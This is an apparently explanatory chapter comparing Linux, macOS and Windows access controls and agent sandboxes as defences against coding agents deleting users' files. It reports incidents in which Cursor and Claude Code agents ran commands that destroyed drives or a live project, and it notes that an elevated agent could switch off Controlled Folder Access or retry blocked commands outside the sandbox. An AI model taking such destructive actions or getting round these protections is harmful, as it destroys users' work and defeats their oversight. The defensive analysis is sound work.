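AppArmor confines only programs that have a profile, and all others run under the ordinary permission bits alone. AppArmor's introduction describes this as default deny within a profile and, on most machines, default allow across the system.

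Cowan (2004) defended this approach in *Opinion re an interesting article on Linux security*, when very few of the roughly 6,000 applications in Debian had profiles. Cowan argued that the important question was whether "all the threatened applications" had one. An intruder threatens a web server or a mail program by sending it hostile data. A coding agent can delete the wrong folder without any intruder, so a search for threatened applications could easily miss the agent.

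Ubuntu's documentation shows a sample system with 119 profiles loaded, 24 of them in enforce mode. Many of the others may not restrict anything. Ubuntu 24.04 limits the use of user namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own set of user IDs and that many sandboxes depend on. Some applications, such as the editor Visual Studio Code, need this feature, so Ubuntu's developers gave them profiles in "unconfined" mode, which allow it and restrict nothing else.

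According to Launchpad's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default*, the developers planned no such profiles for `unshare` and `bwrap` because both tools can start any program in a new namespace. A shell can also launch any program, so a useful general profile for one is hard to write. Stock Ubuntu appears to have no restrictive profile for a shell, a general-purpose editor or a coding agent.

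Debian also relies on profiles for particular programs, many of which come with the software they cover. Its version of AppArmor lacks some features of the profile language, according to Debian's manual. On either system, `sudo aa-status` lists the loaded profiles and their modes, so Anna can use it to check whether her agent has one.

Ubuntu under WSL, the Linux environment inside Windows, has AppArmor installed but not enabled. Ubuntu's *Security overview for Ubuntu on WSL* explains that the WSL kernel lacks features AppArmor needs. Mike Wolak's accident happened on Ubuntu under WSL, but AppArmor's default profiles would probably not have prevented it on an ordinary Ubuntu machine either.

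### Home and whole-disk deletion

On stock Ubuntu, Anna's terminal, her shell, the agent and `rm` all run unconfined. If the agent deletes her home directory, AppArmor doesn't stop it. If the agent runs `sudo rm -rf /*`, `rm` has root's rights and no profile, so it can delete the system as well as everyone's files.

Suppose the agent runs under the profile above, in enforce mode, and issues the command from the December 2025 accident, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The shell and `rm` inherit the agent's profile. `rm` deletes the three project folders and then starts on the home directory. It can list Anna's documents but has no `w` permission for them, so each deletion fails and her thesis is not deleted. As under the SELinux policy for agents, `rm` also reaches the project through `~/` and deletes everything in it except `data`. The top folder, `site`, remains because `/home/anna/site/**`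 doesn't match it.

The profile should also stop whole-disk deletion. It grants none of root's capabilities, and `sudo` needs several of them to change user, so `sudo` should fail. If Anna had started the agent from a root shell, `rm` still couldn't delete anything outside the project and `/tmp`. The `owner` condition would then protect most of the project too, because root doesn't own Anna's files.

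| System | Home deletion | Whole-disk deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Stock Ubuntu or Debian | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Agent under the profile above | Deletes most of the project, and other personal files survive | Fails outside the project and `/tmp` |

These results follow from the rules and not from test deletions.

### What a child program inherits

The profile helps only if its limits also apply to the shells, compilers and test scripts that the agent starts, and to whatever those start in turn. Cowan and colleagues made inheritance the default in SubDomain, so that a confined program couldn't shed its limits by starting another one. Current AppArmor profiles have to state what happens each time:

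| Letters in the rule for the shell | What the shell runs under | Home deletion through that shell |
|---|---|---|
| `ix` | The agent's profile | Stopped outside the project |
| `cx` | A separate profile written inside the agent's | Depends on that profile |
| `px` | The shell's own profile; without one, the shell doesn't start | The agent can't run commands on stock Ubuntu |
| `pux` | The shell's own profile; without one, no profile | Succeeds on stock Ubuntu |
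| `ux` | No profile | Succeeds |

With `ux`, every shell command would run with Anna's full rights. The profile would still restrict the harness's built-in file editor, and `aa-status` would still list the profile in enforce mode, so Anna might reasonably think the agent was confined. The manual page warns that a profile using `ux` provides "negligible security".

`pux` is easier to choose by mistake because it looks like a careful compromise. It runs a program under the program's own profile if one exists, and unconfined otherwise. Stock Ubuntu has no profile for the shell, so the shell runs unconfined.

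Using `ix` everywhere means the profile must allow every program the agent starts, directly or indirectly. A compiler starts helper programs stored in other folders, and the agent then runs the program it has just built. The sample profile therefore permits execution throughout `/usr` and in the project. If a tool is stored anywhere else, such as a hidden folder in the home directory, the agent can't start it until Anna adds a rule. She might be tempted to use `ux`, which would fix the error immediately but also remove the profile's limits on that tool.

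### Snaps and permission prompts

Ubuntu applies AppArmor to many desktop applications through the snap package format. When the user installs a snap, the program `snapd` generates a profile for it. By default, the application can use its own storage and a minimal set of system resources. Ubuntu's *Permissions Prompting* explains that the developer can request more access through interfaces, each of which adds rules to the profile.

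The `home` interface lets a snap read and write the user's files in the home directory, except hidden files and folders at the top level, whose names begin with a dot. These include `~/.ssh`, which holds keys for logging in to other machines, and many programs' settings. If a snap with this interface tried to delete everything in Anna's home directory, it would delete her thesis, though her keys should remain. The exception doesn't cover hidden folders further down, such as a project's `.git`, so the snap could also delete the project's saved history.

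Permission prompting lets the user decide whether a snap can open a file. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, introduced it in Ubuntu 24.10 as an option for the `home` interface, according to GamingOnLinux (2024). When a snap tries to open a file, `snapd` looks for an earlier decision that covers the request. If it finds none, it asks the user in a dialog, saves the answer as a rule for future requests, and passes the decision to AppArmor. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reports that users of Ubuntu 26.04 still have to turn prompting on in the Security Center.

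Ubuntu's prompts cover only snaps, whereas Apple applies the macOS privacy system to all apps. The prompts therefore don't cover a command-line agent that Anna installs with a package manager such as npm or with a script from the developer's website. Development tools that come as snaps, such as Visual Studio Code, often use "classic" confinement, which gives them the same access as ordinary programs. An agent in Visual Studio Code's built-in terminal therefore runs without the snap restrictions or the prompts.

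A developer could package an agent as a fully confined snap. The shells the agent started would be confined too, but the agent would have trouble using the compilers and other tools Anna had installed on her system.

### Comparisons with SELinux

Chen, Li and Mao (2009), in *Analyzing and Comparing the Protection Quality of Security Enhanced Operating Systems*, compared the default policies of Linux distributions, on the grounds that very few people change them. Their software combined each policy with the ordinary permissions and the list of running services, then searched for attack paths. A path is a set of programs that an attacker would have to take over to reach a goal, and the researchers counted only minimal paths, in which every program was necessary. In the main test, an attacker on the network wanted to load hostile code into the kernel.

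| System | Paths through one program | Paths through two programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 8.04 Server, ordinary permissions only | 7 | Not reported |
| Ubuntu 8.04 Server with SELinux | 6 | 97 |
| Ubuntu 8.04 Server with AppArmor | 3 | 34 |
| Fedora 8 with SELinux | 1 | 13 |

AppArmor did better than SELinux on Ubuntu, where the SELinux policy meaningfully confined only one of seven network services running as root. But Fedora's SELinux policy had the fewest attack paths, so the result depended more on the policy than on whether the system identified files by label or by path. The attack-path counts treat every program as equally easy to attack. The AppArmor profiles also came from an optional package, so a standard installation may have had weaker protection.

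The study, which measured attacks, found that neither system offered strong protection if an attacker left a program on the machine and a user later ran it, because both left unfamiliar programs unconfined. A newly installed agent would also run unconfined, so neither system would offer strong protection against its mistakes.

Whether people can write their own policies is a separate question. Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011), in *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, asked 39 people to confine two programs with SELinux, AppArmor and the researchers' own system, FBAC-LSM. Most were computing students or members of Linux and security groups. Each person used all three systems, in random order, after watching instructional videos. One of the programs was the Opera web browser:

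| Result for Opera | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy created and enforced | 7 of 31 (23%) | 25 of 38 (66%) | 35 of 39 (90%) |
| Browser still ran under that policy | 3 of 7 | 14 of 25 | 34 of 35 |
| Enforced policy and working browser | 10% | 37% | 87% |

The SELinux column leaves out seven virtual machines that no longer started, apparently because of rules the participants had written. With AppArmor, another ten people created a profile but left it in complain mode, probably without realising.

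The second program was a Tetris game that the researchers had altered to behave like a Trojan horse. AppArmor's tool monitored the game as it ran and asked participants to approve or refuse each access. Of those who ended up with an enforced profile, 74% had let the game read the file of scrambled passwords. Some people clicked "Allow" as fast as they could, and even security professionals missed the suspicious requests.

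The researchers had designed the winning system themselves, and the tools date from around 2009, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about AppArmor today. Learned rules are probably still hard to review. An agent makes this harder, because its commands change with every task and one training session can't cover everything it will need.

Later research has not settled either comparison. A 2012 follow-up by Schreuders and colleagues used participants' comments to suggest changes to all three systems. Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Playing in the Sandbox*, studied Seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts which system calls a program may make. Seven developers who already knew Seccomp confined the same program in different ways. No published study appears to have repeated the earlier tests with current versions of SELinux and AppArmor, or to have asked people to write a profile for a coding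 agent.

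## Windows: integrity levels and protected folders

Windows applies a mandatory control to every process, so nobody has to write a profile for an agent first. According to Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control*, each process and object has an integrity level, and a process may not write to an object with a higher level than its own. Microsoft introduced the rule in Windows Vista. On a normal installation, the rule doesn't protect Anna's thesis from her agent, because both have the same level.

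### Integrity levels

Each Windows process has an access token, a record of its user, the user's groups and any special privileges. The token also contains the integrity level. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* defines five:

| Level | Value | Typical processes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | 0x0000 | Those of anonymous users |
| Low | 0x1000 | Programs built to handle risky input, such as Internet Explorer in Protected Mode |
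| Medium | 0x2000 | Nearly everything a user starts |
| High | 0x3000 | Programs run as administrator |
| System | 0x4000 | Windows services |

By default, a process $S$ may write to an object $O$ only if

$$\text{level}(S) \geq \text{level}(O)$$

Windows enforces only the half of Biba's integrity model that stops a process from writing to a higher level. A process may still read data from a lower level. If the levels permit a write, Windows then checks the object's access control list, which states what each user and group may do. No setting turns the integrity check off, whereas root can suspend SELinux with one command.

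A new process normally inherits its parent's level. If Anna starts an agent from an ordinary terminal, the harness, the shell and the deletion command all run at medium. Windows leaves most files unlabelled and treats an unlabelled file as medium, so her documents, photographs and source code are at medium too. Because the command and the files are at the same level, the rule allows the deletion.

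Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* says the mechanism is meant to restrict less trustworthy programs running under the same user account, particularly unknown code from the internet. A browser at the low level could read Anna's thesis but not change it. An agent that she installs on purpose is a different case, because it starts at medium, like her word processor.

She could use the levels to separate the agent from her documents, but both ways cause problems. If she gave the thesis a high label, a medium-level agent could not overwrite it, but her word processor could not save changes to it either. If she instead gave the agent's program file and the project folder low labels, Windows would start the agent at low, its shells would inherit that level, and an attempt to delete the home directory would fail on every medium file. But Microsoft warns that programs generally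 need design changes to run correctly at low. The agent could no longer save its settings or use a package manager's cache until she labelled those folders low too.

### System files and administrators

Windows protects its own files mainly with access control lists, which are discretionary. According to Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista*, the list for the Program Files folder typically gives administrators full control and lets other users only read and run what is there. The files have no high integrity label. One small exception is that files placed directly in the top folder of the system drive, `C:\`, get a high label.

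Most files in `C:\Windows` have a stricter list. They belong to TrustedInstaller, the identity of the Windows service that installs updates, and even administrators may only read and run them. If an agent runs a deletion command there as administrator, it gets "Access is denied". But an administrator can take ownership of a file and then rewrite its permissions. Many web pages recommend this for persistent errors, and an agent trying to repair something could follow that advice. On a Mac, root cannot override System Integrity Protection this way while macOS is running.

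When an administrator logs in, Windows creates two tokens. Ordinary programs get the one with medium integrity, in which membership of the Administrators group grants nothing. If Anna opens a terminal with "Run as administrator" and accepts the prompt from User Account Control (UAC), the terminal gets the other token, which has high integrity, an active Administrators group and privileges such as taking ownership of files. An agent started from that terminal inherits this token. If she turns UAC off, every program she starts from her administrator account gets it too.

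An elevated agent can delete installed programs mostly because it has the Administrators group's permissions, not because it runs at a higher integrity level. Windows treats Program Files as medium integrity, so a medium-level agent already passes the integrity check there, and only the access control list stops it.

### Controlled Folder Access

Controlled Folder Access, part of the antivirus program Microsoft Defender, can distinguish between programs at the same integrity level. Microsoft's *Protect important folders with controlled folder access* describes it as a defence against ransomware, which encrypts people's files and demands payment. Only trusted programs may change or delete files in the protected folders.

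Controlled folder access is off by default because it sometimes blocks legitimate programs, according to Which?'s *This setting on your Windows computer can protect you from hackers*. It also works only if Defender is the active antivirus program and has real-time protection on, according to TweakTown's *This Windows security feature protects Documents from ransomware*.

The default list contains each user's Documents, Pictures, Videos, Music and Favorites folders, and some shared folders. Anna can add folders but cannot remove the default ones. The list omits Desktop and Downloads, although Microsoft's introduction on the same page mentions downloads. She would do well to add both folders.

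Defender decides which programs to trust from how common they are and whether they have ever behaved maliciously. A popular coding agent could pass both tests even if it often makes mistakes. According to Microsoft's *Customize controlled folder access*, the programs Windows automatically trusts don't appear in the list users see, so Anna can't look up whether her agent is one of them.

The agent's own reputation may not matter much, though, because a shell or an interpreter often makes the actual change:

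| How the agent deletes a file | Program that makes the request | Likely treatment in a protected folder |
|---|---|---|
| `Remove-Item` in PowerShell | PowerShell | Blocked, unless someone has added PowerShell as an allowed app |
| `rmdir` or `del` in Command Prompt | `cmd.exe` | Unclear |
| A Python or Node.js script | The interpreter | Unclear |
| The harness's own file tool | The harness or its interpreter | Depends on reputation |

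Microsoft explicitly documents only the first row. It classes PowerShell as a scripting engine and doesn't trust it by default. The customization guide uses `cmd.exe` as its example of a program to allow, which suggests that Defender sometimes blocks Command Prompt but doesn't establish whether it does so by default.

The outcome may also vary between computers. Eric (2024), in *Defensive Technology*, traced one warning about `ping.exe`, a network testing tool, to a graphics driver that had opened the disk for writing while `ping.exe` was shutting down. Defender can also treat a process as untrusted because an untrusted module has loaded into it. Anna can test how Defender treats her agent by asking the agent to delete a spare file in Documents.

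Allowing PowerShell would solve an agent's permission errors, but it would also let every other PowerShell script change Anna's documents. In a March 2026 support thread, *I have programs that are trying to manage files*, Gingold (2026) asked for help with a development tool that could not write to a folder. A Microsoft moderator suggested allowing the tool, moving the project to an unprotected location such as `C:\Dev`, or temporarily turning the protection off. Moving the project would be better for Anna than allowing PowerShell, because the agent could edit the project while her thesis stayed in a protected folder. An agent running with administrator rights could also turn the protection off unasked, with one PowerShell command, while trying to fix a blocked tool.

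Microsoft also plans permissions closer to those on macOS. Its *Strengthening Windows trust and security through user transparency and consent* (2026) describes a plan to let users see which apps can access sensitive resources, including the file system, and to require AI agents to meet higher standards of transparency.

### The Cursor drive deletions

In mid-2026, several users reported that Cursor's agent had tried to delete one folder and instead started deleting from the top of a drive. The commands had this form:

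`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"C:\Users\anna\Desktop\old\""`

`rmdir /s /q` deletes a folder and everything in it without a confirmation prompt. The agent put a backslash before each inner quotation mark, which in many programming languages makes the mark part of the text. Command Prompt doesn't follow that convention, and it probably read the first backslash as a separate path, `\`, which means the top of the current drive. One user's log fits this explanation, because the paths in it begin with a backslash and have no drive letter.

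That log comes from the thread *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. On 15 June the user asked the agent to move a project from the desktop to drive D. The move succeeded, and the agent then tried to remove the empty folder left behind. According to the user, about 200 GB disappeared, the command printed some 95 kilobytes of "access denied" messages, and Windows needed reinstalling. The user later recovered the command from Cursor's records.

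If Cursor was running at the normal medium level, these rules applied as `rmdir` worked through the drive:

| Location | Integrity rule | Access control list | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own folders | Allows deletion | Gives the user full control | Deleted |
| Program Files | Allows deletion | Lets the user only read and run files | "Access denied" |
| Most of `C:\Windows` | Allows deletion | Lets the user only read and run files | "Access denied" |

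The mandatory rule therefore stopped almost nothing, and the refusals came from discretionary permissions, as in Mike Wolak's accident on Linux. The user also reported losing most of the software in Program Files and AppData. The AppData loss fits the table, because AppData is inside the user's own folder and many programs install themselves there. Large losses from Program Files would mean that some folders had looser permissions or that Cursor was running as administrator. The log shows refusals for at least one program in Program Files.

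*Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command* describes an earlier case in which administrator rights made a difference. On 13 May, a user running Cursor as administrator on a Windows server typed only "sync". While trying to fix a permission problem, the agent ran a deletion command with the same quoting error. The user reported losing about 250 GB, with damage to the web server, databases, browsers and Cursor itself. Administrators normally have full control over such files, so both checks would have allowed most of these deletions.

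*Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* describes a command that started at the top of drive D and deleted an image-generation program and some games. Windows usually lets any logged-in user change files on a second drive, so it would have done little to block the deletion. `rmdir` also bypasses the Recycle Bin.

These are the users' own accounts, and nobody has published an independent check of the losses. Cursor's staff did confirm that nested quotation marks can reduce a path to the root of the drive. In the thread *Critical incident*, they told another user, whose Documents folder had disappeared, that a permitted command on Windows runs with the user's rights anywhere on the disk. Controlled Folder Access might have saved the documents in such cases, but only if the user had turned it on and Defender didn't treat `cmd.exe` as trusted.

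### The junction incident

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. The developer has since deleted the post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov (2026) describes the incident in detail in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

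The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but open folders elsewhere on the disk. Many of them led into the live project. The script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted the contents of the folders they led to.

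At each junction, Windows followed the link and then checked the script's rights to the real file behind it. The script was presumably running at medium integrity, the live files were unlabelled and so also medium, and the developer had permission to delete them. The integrity rule and the access control list therefore both allowed the deletions. The script logged 55,550 deletions, only 7,332 of them in the old mirror. It also damaged the folder that holds the project's Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine. The agent reported the damage itself, but only after the script had finished.

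This programming error is easy to make. In Python, for example, `os.path.islink`, the standard test for a symbolic link, returns false for a junction, so a script that relies on it will treat the junction as a real folder. The `rmdir /s` command that caused the Cursor deletions would have removed each junction without entering it.

Because Windows checks the real file and not the link, integrity levels could have prevented the loss. If the mirror had a low label and the cleanup script ran at low integrity, the script could have emptied the mirror but could not have deleted any live files. Few people would set that up for a routine refresh. Controlled Folder Access would have helped only if the project was in a protected folder and Defender did not classify the program running the script as trusted. In that case, the agent might not have been able to do its ordinary work on the project.

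### Home and whole-disk deletion

The table gives the expected results for the two standard mistakes, inferred from the rules rather than from test deletions. The last column assumes that Anna has turned on Controlled Folder Access with its default folders and that Defender blocks the shell.

| Mistake | Default Windows installation | With Controlled Folder Access |
|---|---|---|
| Home deletion | Deletes nearly all of Anna's files | Documents, Pictures, Videos and Music survive; Desktop, Downloads and most application data do not |
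| Whole-disk deletion | Deletes most installed programs and every user's files; most of `C:\Windows` survives | The same, except that the protected folders survive |

Some other files should survive in every case, because Windows normally refuses to delete a file that a running program has open. These include the file that stores Anna's Windows settings, which is open while she is logged in. After a home deletion, she could therefore probably still log in, but to a nearly empty account.

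If the agent tried to delete everything on the disk, Windows might still start, because TrustedInstaller owns most of the files it needs. But the agent would have deleted drivers' support files, shared application data and most programs, and Anna would probably have to reinstall Windows.

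## Sandboxes and separate accounts for agents

An administrator has to write rules for Anna's agent before SELinux or AppArmor can protect her home directory from it. A sandbox avoids that step. It gives a program and its child processes fewer rights than the user who started them, and the harness can apply it to each command it runs.

### Landlock

Landlock is a Linux security module that uses the same kernel hooks as SELinux and AppArmor. Those two load their policy for the whole machine, but any process can give Landlock rules for itself, without root's help. A harness can use it like this:

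1. The harness starts a child process, which creates a rule set and lists the kinds of access it will control, such as writing, creating and deleting files.
2. The child adds rules, each of which permits some of those kinds of access below a particular folder.
3. The child applies the rule set to itself. From then on, the kernel refuses any controlled access that no rule permits.
4. The child starts the shell that runs the model's command. The shell and everything it starts inherit the restriction.

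No system call removes a rule set. A process can add another one, but then every set must permit the access. If rule set $i$ controls the kinds of access $H_i$ and contains rules $R_i$, each made up of a folder $d$ and a set of permitted operations $P$, Landlock allows operation $op$ on object $O$ when

$$\bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \big(\, op \notin H_i \ \lor\ \exists\, (d, P) \in R_i : O \text{ is below } d \text{ and } op \in P \,\big)$$

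Each new rule set adds another condition to this formula, so it can only restrict access further. The ordinary permission bits still apply.

Suppose the rule set controls writing and deleting but not reading, and permits changes only in Anna's project (`/home/anna/site`) and a temporary folder. The agent runs the command from the December 2025 accident, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. `rm` deletes the three project folders and then lists the home directory, which it may still read. The permission bits would allow it to delete her thesis, but no Landlock rule permits changes in the thesis folder, so `rm` prints "Permission denied" and moves on. `rm` also reaches the project through `~/` and empties it, as it does under the SELinux and AppArmor rules.

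An attempt to delete the whole disk also fails. A process without special privileges must give up the ability to gain rights from the programs it starts before it can apply a Landlock rule set, so `sudo` can't make the deletion command run as root.

All this depends on where Anna starts the agent, because many harnesses treat the current folder as the project. A terminal normally opens in her home directory, and if she launches the agent there, the sandbox will permit changes to everything in that directory.

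### Seatbelt

On macOS, harnesses use Seatbelt, Apple's sandbox for individual programs. It relies on the TrustedBSD framework, as System Integrity Protection does, but takes its rules from a text profile that the harness can write for each command. A minimal profile for Anna's project might be:

```
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny file-write*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/anna/site"))
```

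Later rules override earlier ones. The profile first allows everything, then forbids all writing, then permits writing in the project. Deletion counts as writing, so trying to delete the home directory has the same outcome as under Landlock.

Seatbelt checks a path after following any links in it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* gives the example of `/tmp`, which on a Mac is a link to `/private/tmp`. If a harness needs to write temporary files there, its sandbox rules have to use `/private/tmp`.

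### Bubblewrap

Bubblewrap, a Linux tool, works differently. It gives a program its own arrangement of the file tree, built from pieces of the real one, and uses a kernel feature called namespaces instead of the security hooks. This command starts an agent with a temporary home directory:

```
bwrap --ro-bind / / --dev /dev --proc /proc \
  --tmpfs /home/anna \
  --bind /home/anna/site /home/anna/site \
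  --chdir /home/anna/site \
  /usr/local/bin/agent
```

The first line makes the whole disk visible but read-only and supplies the device and process folders that programs expect. `--tmpfs` then covers Anna's home directory with an empty one held in memory, and `--bind` puts the real project back inside it, with write access.

If the agent now deletes `~/`, `rm` finds only the temporary files and the project, and empties both. The thesis survives because it isn't in the agent's file tree, so `rm` doesn't try to delete it or print an error about it. Under Landlock, the same mistake would produce a long list of permission errors that might alert the model or Anna.

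A temporary home directory also creates a new way to lose work. If Anna asks for a summary of her notes and the agent saves it as `~/summary.md`, the agent can read the file back and report success, but the file disappears when the sandbox closes.

Harnesses often omit the temporary home directory and mount the real one read-only. Deletion then fails with "Read-only file system", but the agent can still read Anna's settings and documents.

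### Who can lift the restriction

These limits are mandatory for the agent, because neither the model's commands nor the programs they start can remove them. But Anna chooses the writable folders and can leave the sandbox off, so the limits are discretionary for her. The 1998 definition from Loscocco and colleagues requires an administrator to tightly control the policy, so a sandbox on a personal laptop doesn't qualify as mandatory.

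A company can bring sandboxing closer to mandatory access control. Anthropic lets administrators turn on the sandbox in Claude Code for every employee, stop the program from starting if the sandbox is unavailable, and forbid retries outside it. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* describes similar controls for Copilot. But the harness enforces these settings, and the kernel has no rule that an agent must run in a sandbox. An employee who installs a different harness therefore gets only the sandboxing that harness provides.

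### What the harnesses ship

Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses in 2026. Some details have changed since, so the table uses the makers' documentation where it is more recent.

| Harness | Sandbox by default? | Main mechanism | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Seatbelt on macOS, Bubblewrap on Linux, none on native Windows | Anthropic |
| Codex | Yes, in the default permissions mode | Seatbelt, Bubblewrap, and a separate design for Windows | OpenAI's *Sandbox* |
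| Cursor | Yes, with a fallback | Landlock on Linux | Zhong and colleagues |
| Gemini CLI | No | Docker container | Zhong and colleagues |
| Copilot CLI | No, but stays on once enabled | Microsoft's execution containers; needs Bubblewrap on Linux | GitHub |
| OpenCode | None available | None | Zhong and colleagues |

When a command fails in the sandbox, a harness with a fallback offers to run it again outside it. Codex also has a fallback, as do Claude Code and Copilot once the user has turned on their sandboxes.

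Codex's Linux sandbox shows the clearest change. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the sandbox combined Landlock with Seccomp, which filters system calls. The developers' notes in *linux sandbox* now list Bubblewrap as the default and Landlock as a legacy option.

Newer products differ on whether the sandbox is on by default. The code editor Zed has had its sandbox on for everyone since release 1.14. The Kilo coding agent's sandbox is off by default, according to Kilo's *Sandboxing*. OpenClaw, a personal agent that people often leave running, also ships with its sandbox off, although its developers recommend turning it on to limit damage "when the model does something dumb". Having the sandbox on by default reduces the risk only for people who leave it on, and users had mostly switched off Codex's protection before the GPT-5.6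 deletions.

#### When the sandbox fails to start

An agent may run commands without a sandbox even when its sandbox setting is on. Claude Code does this by default if a required package is missing, whereas Kilo refuses to run the affected tool.

Ubuntu's AppArmor restriction on user namespaces can cause this failure, because Bubblewrap needs those namespaces. Anthropic's instructions are to add an AppArmor profile that exempts only Bubblewrap, while OpenAI suggests lifting the restriction for the whole machine. Anthropic's approach is better for Anna because it keeps the restriction in force for her other programs.

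She can test the sandbox by asking the agent to create an empty file in her home directory. If the agent succeeds, and she didn't start it in that directory, the sandbox isn't working. Typing the command herself isn't a reliable test, because Claude Code usually runs what she types outside the sandbox.

#### Tools outside the sandbox

In Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The harness's own tools for editing and writing files run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules. So an agent that can't delete the thesis with `rm` might still overwrite it with the editing tool, if Anna approves the edit or has a rule that allows it. VS Code's sandbox is likewise described as covering "supported processes, not every tool".

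Anthropic offers a separate program, the sandbox runtime, that runs the whole harness inside Seatbelt or Bubblewrap. It is still a research preview, and it needs more setup because the harness must be able to write its own settings and contact the model.

### Limits on writing and limits on reading

Most of these sandboxes restrict writing much more than reading:

| Harness | Where commands may write | What commands may read |
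|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys |
| Codex | The workspace | Files almost anywhere |
| Copilot CLI | The working folder, temporary folders, Git metadata and some build caches | The repository and selected system and tool folders, but not the whole home directory |
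| Zed | Open projects, except Git metadata | Most of the disk |
| Kilo | Explicitly allowed locations | Anything the user can read |

The Codex entry comes from Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, and the Zed entry comes from Zed's documentation.

The limit on writing is enough to protect Anna's files from deletion. Limits on reading protect her secrets, and they also help prevent accidents, because an agent that can read a stored password or key may use it to change something on another machine. Claude Code can block reading outside the working folders and hide particular credential files, but Anna has to configure both.

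Sandboxes differ in whether they let an agent write to the project's `.git` folder, where Git stores its metadata. Zed's sandbox blocks commands from writing there, so committed work should survive even if the agent empties the rest of the project, but the agent can't commit new work from the sandboxed terminal without further permission. Copilot allows writes to the metadata, so the agent can commit but can also delete the history. Claude Code protects only certain files in `.git`, such as the configuration and the scripts that Git runs automatically.

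### Fewer approval prompts

The makers of these harnesses promote sandboxes partly as a way to reduce approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts tend to approve everything. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Code* reports that sandboxed commands need fewer permission prompts, and OpenAI makes the same case for Codex. Their reasoning is that Anna doesn't have to judge each command once she has approved the area in which all of them can act.

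Claude Code can run its sandbox in two modes. Regular mode keeps the usual prompts. In auto-allow mode, the harness runs most sandboxed commands without asking, with exceptions such as an `rm` command that it recognises as aimed at a critical path.

Auto-allow mode gives up some protection inside the project. A command that overwrites uncommitted work stays within the sandbox, so it runs without a prompt, even if Anna has set the file-editing tools to ask her first. How much protection she loses depends on how carefully she would have read the prompt. Many people in the survey by Zhong and colleagues had approved everything in advance, and for them a sandbox with no prompts is a clear improvement. For someone who reads every command, it protects the home directory but leaves the project less protected.

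### Sandlock and the price of a sandbox

An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a delay in starting each one would soon become noticeable. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox designed for this pattern of use. It needs no root access or container image.

If what a rule allows is clear before the command starts, as with "write only in this folder", Sandlock gives the rule to Landlock or Seccomp, and the kernel enforces it directly. If the decision depends on what the program does, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox, which can refuse the call or carry it out on the program's behalf. For example, the supervisor can check the address of a network connection before making it. If neither method can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock refuses the operation.

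The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a run. Installing a project's packages requires the internet, but running its tests may not. When the supervisor detects that the test program has started, it can block network access for the rest of the run.

Wang and Zheng compared approximate starting times:

| Method | Time to start | Added waiting at 30 commands a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | 0.2 seconds |
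| Firejail or Bubblewrap | 30 ms | 0.9 seconds |
| Firecracker, a small virtual machine | 100 ms | 3 seconds |
| gVisor, which runs a second kernel as an ordinary program | 200 ms | 6 seconds |
| Docker without root | 300 ms | 9 seconds |

The last column is the starting time multiplied by 30. It overstates the delay from containers and virtual machines in normal use, because a harness can start one at the beginning of a session and run every command inside it.

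Once running, the database server Redis handled as many requests under Sandlock as without it, within measurement noise. But Redis is a fairly easy test of file restrictions compared with a large build, which opens and creates thousands of files. Sandlock's option to capture file changes sends many of those calls through the supervisor. Still, a start of 6 ms, or even Bubblewrap's 30 ms, is too short for most users to notice, so speed is a weak reason to go without a sandbox.

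### The objection from broken builds

Compatibility is a much better reason. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, sandboxes blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. The harness then offered to run the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, users turned the sandbox off.

Anthropic's troubleshooting page lists more failures of this kind. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither does Watchman, which some JavaScript tests use to detect changed files. Most database drivers can't connect, even to a server the user has approved, because they don't use the proxy that carries the sandbox's traffic. On a Mac, Git can't use SSH to send work to a server, and several cloud tools fail when they check a server's certificate.

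Harness makers have several replies, and each gives up a different amount of protection:

- **Add a folder.** If a package manager only needs to write to its cache, Anna can make that folder writable and keep everything else as it was. Copilot already permits some build and package caches, and typing `/sandbox policy npm install` shows what access that command would get without running it.
- **Exempt a tool.** Claude Code can run all commands that begin with, say, `docker compose` outside the sandbox. These commands then have Anna's full rights. A container can mount her home directory, so this exemption could expose her thesis to a mistake in a configuration file.
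- **Approve one retry.** This keeps the sandbox for later commands, but brings back the prompts it was meant to reduce. It can also happen without a prompt. If Anna once told Claude Code always to allow a certain command, that rule also approves running it outside the sandbox.

Zhong and colleagues add that Landlock can't loosen its rules for a running process, and that Bubblewrap and Docker fix the file tree at launch. This is only a small obstacle for a harness that starts a new sandbox for each command. When Anna adds a folder to Claude Code's settings, the next command can use it. But a long build that fails at the last step would still have to start again.

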